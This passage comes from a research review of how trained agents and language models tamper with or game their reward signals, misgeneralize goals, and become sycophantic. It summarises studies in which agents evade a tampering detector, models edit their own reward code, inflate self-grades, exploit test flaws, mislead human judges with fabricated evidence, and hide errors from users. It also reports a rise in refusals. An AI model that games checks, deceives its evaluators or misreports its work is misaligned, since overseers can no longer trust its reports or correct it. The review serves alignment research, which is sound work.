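The last row gives the rate of accidental disturbance, which decoupled approval with policy gradients matches. But most of the fall from 78% came with the switch from pursuing future reward to pursuing immediate approval, before decoupling was added. After that switch, the agents no longer sought out the blocks and tampered only when collecting apples brought them next to them. Each figure averages only two or three training runs, and tampering by the reward-trained agents varied by about 20 percentage points between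 runs.

The penalty failed even though its detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent. The new agent learned to shift each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. A penalty worked better in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026). A deep Q-network had reached nearly the maximum measured reward with a true reward of zero, and a penalty aimed at the tricks it had found eliminated them. However, this penalty measured the gap between the two rewards exactly, which a designer can rarely arrange, and the experiment used a single fixed layout.

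When tampering takes preparation, a short planning horizon is enough to prevent it. In Camera Dropbox, a gridworld from *MONA*, the agent should push one box into a hole, but it can first block a camera with another box and then score twice. A reproduction, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), found that agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did this in 91.5% of cases, and agents trained by MONA with perfect approval never did. *MONA* found more exploitation with very noisy approval than with none, although agents without approval needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

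Both remedies depend on a supervisor who already knows which actions are good. For decoupled approval, the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards. A human in its place would have to judge actions without seeing their results. The network did not penalise tampering in the main task, so the agents learned neither to seek it nor to avoid it. Uesato and colleagues left open whether the agents would exploit a new way of tampering after training, which depends on how they generalise.

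### A capped reward and a reset button

In those experiments, tampering earned more of the signal than honest work did. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, asked what happens when it earns less. The agents received the usual reward for finishing a task and a second, internal reward modelled on drives such as hunger. They had three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need $h_k$ started at 0.5 and grew with time, and the matching event relieved it. The internal reward at each step was the fall in the total drive $D$:

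$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}), \qquad D(h) = \sum_k h_k^2.$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The agent therefore can't collect more than $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$, whatever it does.

Metoyer then added a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it on the first step gives the full 0.75 reward, and later presses only restore what the agent lost while its needs regrew. The main task, DoorKey, is a gridworld in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. A quick solution earns almost 1. The best policy is to tamper a little and also solve the task. An agent that presses the button once or twice and reaches the goal earned at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts, while one that never reaches the goal can total at most 0.75.

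The agents didn't find this policy. Metoyer trained each one for two million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Without the button, 71 of 80 agents learned DoorKey; with it, only 2 of 80 did. In a second gridworld, KeyCorridor, all 20 agents learned the task without the button and none of 20 did with it. The failed DoorKey agents usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes. In replays, they collected 93–96% of the maximum internal reward.

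The internal reward was helpful until the agents could satisfy it themselves. In one set of DoorKey runs, 11 of 20 agents learned from the task reward alone, 20 of 20 when they also had the internal reward, and 1 of 20 when they had the button too. Charging for each press restored the task:

| Price per press | Agents that learned DoorKey | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
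| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops pressing the button once the penalty for pressing exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer wrongly predicted that real learners would keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and that only 3 of 20 would succeed. However, agents with this penalty did learn more slowly than agents without a button.

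### A failure of learning

Metoyer attributes the failure to the learning process, because the reward itself favours finishing the task. In the proposed explanation, the agent starts by acting at random and, with seven actions available, presses the button about 91 times in a full episode. That should keep its needs low and earn most of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. It then gets relief constantly but the goal reward hardly ever, so the updates mostly adjust when it presses the button.

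The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at some point, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, 7 began to learn the task and then lost it, and the other 70 never learned it. Metoyer didn't test the explanation directly, and all the runs used nearly the same PPO settings, including the setting that encourages random behaviour.

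These agents hardly learned to pursue anything, so they are poor examples of a signal-directed goal, although Metoyer calls the result wireheading. Their choices stayed close to random, and where needs grew slowly they pressed the button on only 6–10% of steps, less than the 14% expected by chance. The experiment is better evidence that an easy signal can prevent a world-directed goal from forming. It also shows a limit of causal diagrams, since an analysis of incentives would correctly find that the best policy solves the task but would not predict what PPO learns.

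Agents without the button sometimes exploited the internal reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. None did so in DoorKey when needs grew slowly, but 18 of 20 did when needs grew about five times faster. This was a poor way to earn even the internal reward, because it left the other two needs unrelieved. In KeyCorridor, agents tried it early in training, and nearly all gave it up.

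In a follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) automatically searched 240 candidate rewards of the same general form and kept those that helped agents learn. One of the selected rewards, which Metoyer tested further, also helped in a task that the search had not used. But when Metoyer added a free reset button to DoorKey, the number of agents that learned the task with this reward fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. The search had never included a button, so it could not favour rewards that still work when one is present.

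### Agents that pursue the wrong thing in the world

An agent that leaves its signal alone may still not pursue what its designer intended. The standard example is a CoinRun agent that Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained with PPO in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. The reward was correct throughout, and the agent couldn't tamper with it. When the coin was placed elsewhere in test levels, the agent usually ran past it. It still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, so its abilities had carried over but the intended goal had not.

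Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. These levels are diverging cases with a correct reward, like the engineer's label on the painted bridge. They separate the coin from the end of the level, but the coin and its picture still always appear together, so the improved agent could be pursuing either the coin or the picture.

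*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents learned to find the coin anywhere in a level even when its position in training varied only within the rightmost fifth. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent using a different algorithm, ACE, learned to go for the coin after training only with coins on the right. It kept learning in the test levels without reward information, so it had examples in which going for the coin and going right diverged, but no labels for them.

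Agents needed more varied training in other games. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then enlarged the area where it could appear. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large, even though going there no longer always worked.

In another maze, agents earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, half the keys were useless, but the agents had learned to pursue keys for their own sake and went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

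A single agent may learn more than one wrong goal. PPO trains two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times and kept going right, so it had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

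Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, so either the colour or the shape could have been its goal. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so its existing tendencies favoured colour. This agent had learned about lines and colours only from its mazes. A language model starts reinforcement learning after training on text about lines, gems, cameras and graders, and it may also have instructions that name the intended target. We can't predict from the gridworld results which goal such a model would learn from the same training.

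## Language models trained where the measurement can be faked

A language model that can predict what a sensor will report after it has been tampered with may also represent that the report is wrong. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests of whether people could extract that information from the model. This information matters to what a model pursues, because a model can prefer a real outcome to a faked measurement of it only if it can tell the two apart.

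### Telling real successes from faked ones

Each example in these tests is a piece of text with several yes-or-no measurements of a single outcome. In a trusted set of easy examples, every measurement matches the outcome. A wider, untrusted set also contains "fake positives", where every measurement is positive but the outcome is false. A detection method must score real positives above fake ones without labels that show which untrusted examples are fake. Its result is the probability that it scores a random real positive above a random fake one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

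| Task | Outcome | Measurements | How they can all mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a diamond in a list | Three properties the vault reports | The program changes the reports or leaves a decoy |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches a profit target | GPT-4's predictions of what three audits would find | The AI plans to deceive the auditor |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features that a rewriter adds if it does | Other conditions add similar features |
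| Function correctness | A function does what its description says | Test results | The tests miss the error |

The vault example comes from "Eliciting Latent Knowledge". In the last task, the tests can give a false pass without any deception, because a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first will pass any test in which the numbers are equal.

Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements, including misleading ones. Most of their methods then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They trained one probe to distinguish trusted examples from those with mixed measurements. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, someone may have tried to fake all three and missed one. They hoped successful tampering would look similar inside the model. They trained another probe to distinguish trusted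 positives from untrusted ones, assuming that fake positives would look least like the trusted ones. A third method erased the information that best predicted the combined measurement, so that a probe trained on the trusted examples would have to use something else, perhaps the outcome itself.

On the diamond task, four methods did much better than simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a probe trained on the true outcomes. Looking for failed tampering worked best on the stories, though it was still far from perfect there. It also beat the baselines on text properties. No method beat the simplest baselines on function correctness.

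The text and function tasks contain no examples where a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence, which may be why the methods struggled there. An AI that tampered only when it was sure to succeed would pose the same problem. Roger and colleagues also created the misleading examples themselves, so their detectors were never tested against a model that had learned to evade them.

Two years later, detection was still unreliable on a related problem. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. They trained detectors on easy, correct examples, then tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty rule on harder questions. No detector worked for every model and task. The best averaged 0.94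 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, even though it was given the unlabelled test questions in advance.

These results suggest that a model trained to predict signals can contain usable information about the state of the world that produces them. They don't show what a model would do with that information if it could earn reward by faking the signals.

### Training on a reward the model can alter

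Denison and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, studied whether language models that learn to game a reward in minor ways can go on to tamper with the reward itself. They trained models on a series of gameable tasks that began with flattery and moved on to more serious exploits, then gave them a task in which the models could edit the code that computed their own reward. In a small fraction of trials, the models edited that code, although no earlier task had trained them to. Retraining the models to behave well on the early tasks made this rarer but didn't eliminate it.

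*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) used four games with different loopholes, including one that let the model change its recorded score. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes, and some of what they learned transferred to other settings to a limited extent. Their ordinary performance scores sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only those scores could have missed the problem. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than exploits learned by imitating another model.

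Africa and Ting tested the effect of control over the reward more directly. They set up the conditions under which manipulation beats honest work in their proof by asking a model for an answer $y$ and then for a grade $g$ between 0 and 1. If the grade is the reward ($\tilde R = g$), a grade of 1 earns the maximum however bad the answer is.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on arithmetic, on classifying film reviews, and on summarising news stories in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

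| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Measured quality of the answer |
| Honest | Yes | Measured quality of the answer |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while measured quality stayed near 0.05. Measured quality in the Control condition was about 0.20. The model's grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. Both of these conditions used the same prompts, so Africa and Ting could attribute the 0.37 difference to the grade's control over the reward.

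Part of the remaining 0.55 may come from the quality measure rather than overconfidence. ROUGE compares the words of a summary with those of a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. Grades also can't go above 1, which leaves little room for inflation on tasks where the measured quality is already high. This may partly explain why inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting instead suggest that ambiguous tasks make manipulation more attractive.

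Once the grade alone set the reward, training no longer favoured better answers, so the poor summaries don't show that Llama gave up good writing for high grades. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic answers right while inflating its grades. The experiment is good evidence that training strengthens manipulation of a signal when manipulation is easy and brings more reward. To find out whether the models had acquired a goal of getting high grades, the experimenters would need to test them on new tasks that offer other ways to get high grades.

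Separating the grade from the reward removed the immediate incentive to inflate the grade. Africa and Ting warn that this might not be enough for a model that understands its situation, since it could still inflate its grades to influence whether developers deploy it.

### Reward hacking that spreads to other behaviour

Developers may accidentally leave flaws in the coding tests they use in commercial training, and a model that exploits these flaws to earn reward without doing the task is reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), using coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its products. They told models about some exploits, through prompts or fine-tuning on synthetic documents, then trained the models with reinforcement learning. The models learned to use the exploits and began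 to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, describes this effect as strong and consistent across all the evaluations, which included tests for sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors.

Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found it earlier in 2025 in models that learned from examples to write insecure code and then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis. It differs from reward-seeking, because a model gains no reward by praising Nazis in answer to an ordinary question. Training on a faulty signal may therefore produce a goal that concerns neither the signal nor the intended result.

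In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom's team at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced Anthropic's experiment with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they suggest, as a rough explanation, that the model generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Yudelson and Ivanov tried a version in which nobody told the models about exploits beforehand.

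| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's own | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes each | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b |
| Source of the exploits | Prompts or synthetic documents | Prompts or synthetic documents | Trial and error |
| Training tasks | Production coding tasks | Programming contests with three exploits | Varied coding tasks with many exploits |
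| Wider misbehaviour | Strong and consistent | Inconsistent | Almost none |

Golechha and colleagues found that when the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to hack under most settings, even though the prompt also asked them not to use the exploits. When the models knew about the exploits only from synthetic documents, the Olmo models learned to hack and the GPT-OSS models didn't. Those Olmo models misbehaved in 6–13% of cases on average, mostly in one evaluation about framing a colleague. One of them misbehaved in 65% of cases there, compared with 2.5% on Betley and colleagues' questions.

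Some of the misbehaviour may not have come from hacking. Training on the synthetic documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before reinforcement learning began. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this in their models. Golechha and colleagues used a stricter judge because the original one had counted gibberish and confusion as misalignment, so their rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

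Yudelson and Ivanov's models hacked reliably in training, and often in new environments where they could easily tell what earned reward. But they scored about zero on all but one of Anthropic's six evaluations, and on that one Kimi had sometimes misbehaved even before training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models mostly learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. The near-zero scores are weak evidence against reward-seeking, since an agent that wants reward has no reason to misbehave when doing so earns none.

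### Why the replications disagree

Some models may be less prone to emergent misalignment, though Kimi and GPT-OSS-120b aren't immune, since both became misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on insecure code. Models can also differ in how readily they use an exploit they know. EleutherAI, a research group, fine-tuned two open models on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new types. Both models found about 35% of the exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

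Another possibility is that documents or prompts about exploits teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of bad AI systems. Hacking might then strengthen the other traits the model associates with those systems, whereas a model that discovers exploits by trial and error might learn them only as useful techniques. This would explain why Yudelson and Ivanov saw so little misalignment, but nobody has tested it separately from the other differences.

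The two replication teams disagree about how the variety of exploits affects misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models memorised three exploits, and that more varied exploits would have produced a general drive and more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied exploits and saw less misalignment. They suggest that a few exploits might encourage a model to see itself as a reward hacker, while many might teach it separate techniques. They admit they thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and they doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's.

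The standard evaluations might also have missed some misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can behave well on the usual questions and badly when a prompt resembles its training data. A reader therefore suggested testing Yudelson and Ivanov's models with the prompts used to train them. Another reader said that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published studies overstate how reliably reward hacking leads to broader misalignment.

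### Removing exploits and adding safety training

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that worked against misalignment: preventing reward hacking, varying the safety training, and telling the model that hacking was acceptable. Training can't reinforce hacking if the model can't exploit its tests. Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models with the exploits disabled, and most of the models that could hack were more misaligned than the comparison models. However, one comparison model also drifted slightly toward misalignment.

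Removing exploits changes what training rewards, but it doesn't determine which goal a model learns. A model whose goal is to pass tests and one whose goal is to write working code will behave alike in a perfectly secure environment, just as robots with different aims all served apricots while the button was out of reach. Environments are also hard to secure. Yudelson and Ivanov thought one set of tests had no universal exploit, but both of their models found one.

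Safety training can improve behaviour in some settings more than in others. Dubiński and colleagues recount that when MacDiarmid and colleagues trained their hacking models on chat-like prompts, misalignment disappeared from chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in evaluations where the model acted as an agent. Training on more varied situations worked better, but a test in familiar situations can't show whether the underlying goal has changed.

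Dubiński and colleagues demonstrated the problem by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. Adding a system prompt to put answers in a code template raised the rate to 25%. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

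Training on the helpful conversations afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 of them, a model previously trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the code template, though this was still about ten times its rate without the template. The helpful conversations had therefore changed behaviour well beyond chat, but some of the misaligned behaviour still depended on context.

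### Telling the model that exploitation is permitted

In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that it may exploit the tests. The model still learns to exploit them, but without having to disobey anyone. Developers then leave the permission out when they use the model. In Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, the technique removes the advantage of reward-seeking.

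MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced misalignment by 75–90%. They suggest that it breaks an association between hacking and bad character that the model had learned from its original training text. Anthropic began using it in training Claude.

Results elsewhere are less clear. In two evaluations, Golechha and colleagues saw the most misalignment after training with inoculation prompts, but they acknowledge that low rates and wide error bars make this hard to interpret. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse and told their models that hacking was terrible and forbidden. The models briefly hacked less, then resumed, and did not become misaligned in other ways.

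Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained with inoculation can still show the unwanted behaviour when a prompt triggers it. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without that prompt, most of these models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the prompt, the inoculated models did so nearly 100% of the time. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which suggests that they were responding more to familiar words than to the instruction's meaning.

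These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on answers the model hadn't written. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering, and both differences seem to help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When given the exact prompt again later, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers written without reasoning first, and 3.1% after training on a different set that included the reasoning.

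The evidence therefore supports inoculation as a way to change behaviour when the permission is absent, but it doesn't show that the model keeps its intended goal throughout training. In the supervised experiments, a harmless instruction with a few familiar words brought back the misbehaviour, which should not happen if the model had kept that goal. Nobody has yet tested thoroughly for such triggers after full reinforcement learning.

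### Rewarding beneficial behaviour

In 2026, OpenAI researchers tried to make good behaviour spread the way bad behaviour had. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with synthetic conversations that tested fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user asked whether a medical study the model had supposedly cited was real, and the model earned reward for retracting the claim.

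A comparison model was trained with the same computing power on the usual data alone. The model trained with the new conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that weren't part of its training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

To test how far the effect could spread, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model using new conversations that were all about health. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. These tasks are diverging cases, and a model that had learned only to behave well in conversations about health should not have improved on them. At 0.400, though, the model still cheated often.

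The reward seems to have mattered more than the topics. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the mixed-topic conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they saw no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they compared. Greater caution explains some of the original gains, since the model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%. But it still improved on 19 of 20 evaluations when they counted only questions that both models answered.

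The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. It improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations drawn from real use, but by only 3.6 percentage points on average. Jagadeesh and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the improvement is real, but they don't rule out that test recognition contributed.

They also tested whether the improvement would survive attempts to undo it. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical guidance, the comparison model's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the beneficially trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. After fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, the beneficially trained model lost 0.07 points on a set of general alignment questions, while a model without reinforcement learning lost 0.46. The second comparison didn't include a model given ordinary reinforcement learning, which might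 have provided some of the same protection.

Of the four approaches, this one has the best evidence that its effect extends beyond the situations used in training. That effect could be a stronger concern for doing the task honestly, or a general habit of giving answers that a careful grader would approve. The training reward was a grader's score, which would have favoured both. To tell them apart, experimenters would need cases where the model knows that a dishonest answer would satisfy even a careful grader.

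## Sycophancy when a judge supplies the signal

A judge who scores an AI system's work is a kind of sensor. The score depends on what the judge can see and what the judge likes, and neither has to match what the designer wants.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgments as the reward. The hand learned a trick instead: it hovered in front of the object, where from the camera's viewpoint it seemed to have hold of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward.

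The clips showed too little depth for judges to tell whether the hand was on the object or only in front of it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. The agent could learn to place the hand in front of the object without having any concept of a judge.

Language models have many more ways to win approval. Sycophancy means telling a judge what will win approval rather than what is true or useful.

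### What the judge cannot see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when a judge sees only part of an AI's work. In their model, a sequence of events $s$ produces observations $o(s)$. The judge forms a belief $B$ about what happened and prefers whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. If $G$ is the true value of the events, training on these preferences maximises

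$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\,G(s'),$$

which is how good the events look to the judge.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the judge reads only the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 10, and a failure with an error message is worth −5. A failure with a hidden error is worth −8, because the user discovers it later. Not trying is worth 0. An empty log could mean that the assistant hid an error or that it never tried. If the judge thinks a hidden error is 25% likely, it values an empty log at $0.25 \times (-8) = -2$.

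| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides any error | 1 | 4 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −2 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors. It would stop only if the judge thought an empty log was more than 62.5% likely to mean a hidden error, because the judge would then rate an empty log below an error message. Hiding errors also works only if the judge doesn't know the assistant's policy. If the assistant always tries and always hides errors, every empty log means a failure, and a perfectly rational judge who knew this would score it correctly.

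Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy, the assistant makes the judge overestimate its work more and earns a higher apparent score. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive.

A distrustful judge creates the opposite problem. Suppose another installation always succeeds but leaves the log empty, and the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant skipped it. The success is worth 10, but the judge values it at 8. A long, detailed log would prove that the work was done, but having to read it reduces the value to the user to 9. The judge would also value that option at 9, so training favours the long log, although the user would be better off without it. Lang and colleagues call this wasteful display "overjustification".

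They prove that if the events fully determine what the judge sees, and the policy that looks best differs from the policy that is best, then the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and applies to the objective as written.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a similar prediction with real judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that includes the robot hand's training, to train two small language models. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for correct decisions.

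| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: a model of people's judgments on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions: a model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The question-answering models learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test a judge wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the ones it wrote before training, so they weren't being lazy.

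When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the problem. They didn't test how the results would change with more time or more capable judges.

When the judge is also the user, a model can adapt to what the user reveals in the conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it hadn't tried.

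In another task, where users discussed problems such as drug use, only 2% gave good ratings to answers that encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while it gave the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Language models played all the users, so the experiment shows that training can produce such targeting, but not how often real users would reward it.

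### What the judge likes

A judge who sees everything relevant may still prefer answers that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model used the comparisons to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

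*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisited the question with three datasets and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs tied, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. People's choices therefore create some pressure towards agreement, but they don't uniformly reward flattery.

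Training can magnify a modest preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a standard form of the training objective, whose ideal solution changes the probability of each answer $y$ according to its reward $r(y)$:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training optimizes for reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees 20% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer one point more than every correction. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 4 and are multiplied by $e^\beta$, so the model agrees about 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 83% with $\beta = 3$. If corrections earned the extra point instead, agreement would fall to about 8% at $\beta = 1$. A model that never agreed before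 this training would still never agree in either case.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion, or an objection to the model's answer, to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average in roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

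This helps explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues got with the reward model used to train Claude 2. Reinforcement learning increased two forms of sycophancy, tailoring feedback to the user's tastes and repeating the user's mistakes. But when they used the same reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the selected answers repeated the user's mistakes less often.

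### How much comes from earlier training

Some sycophancy appears before models are trained on judges' preferences, so those preferences can't have caused it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each major training stage in three families of open models, using three benchmarks. The models learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, before developers trained them on preferences. After the imitation stage, every model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

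SmolLM3, for example, agreed with users' stated opinions 71.4% of the time before imitation, 91.8% after it, and still 91.8% after preference training. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after a further stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

These results are strong evidence that preference training isn't the main cause of sycophancy in these models. Judges may still contribute indirectly, because example answers can come from models that have already learned from people's approval. A new model could then learn the judges' preferences by imitating those answers.

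Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the word "sycophancy" had been used for two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of five open models on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", those models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version gave in to this objection more often than the model it came from, at every level of certainty.

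Preference training didn't always make sycophancy worse. Among the Tülu 3 models, the version trained only on example answers was the most sycophantic, and preference training reduced the problem. In OLMo-2, sycophancy increased at every stage of training.

Yao and colleagues also warn against judging influence by changed answers alone. Suppose a suggestion raises the log-odds of a wrong answer by 1. A model that favours the right answer 60 to 40 will switch, because its lead in log-odds is $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.4$, but a model that favours it 90 to 10 has a lead of about 2.2 and will keep its answer, even though the suggestion influenced both equally. Later training made the models favour their own answers much more strongly, so they could change fewer answers without giving the user's claim any less weight.

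### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

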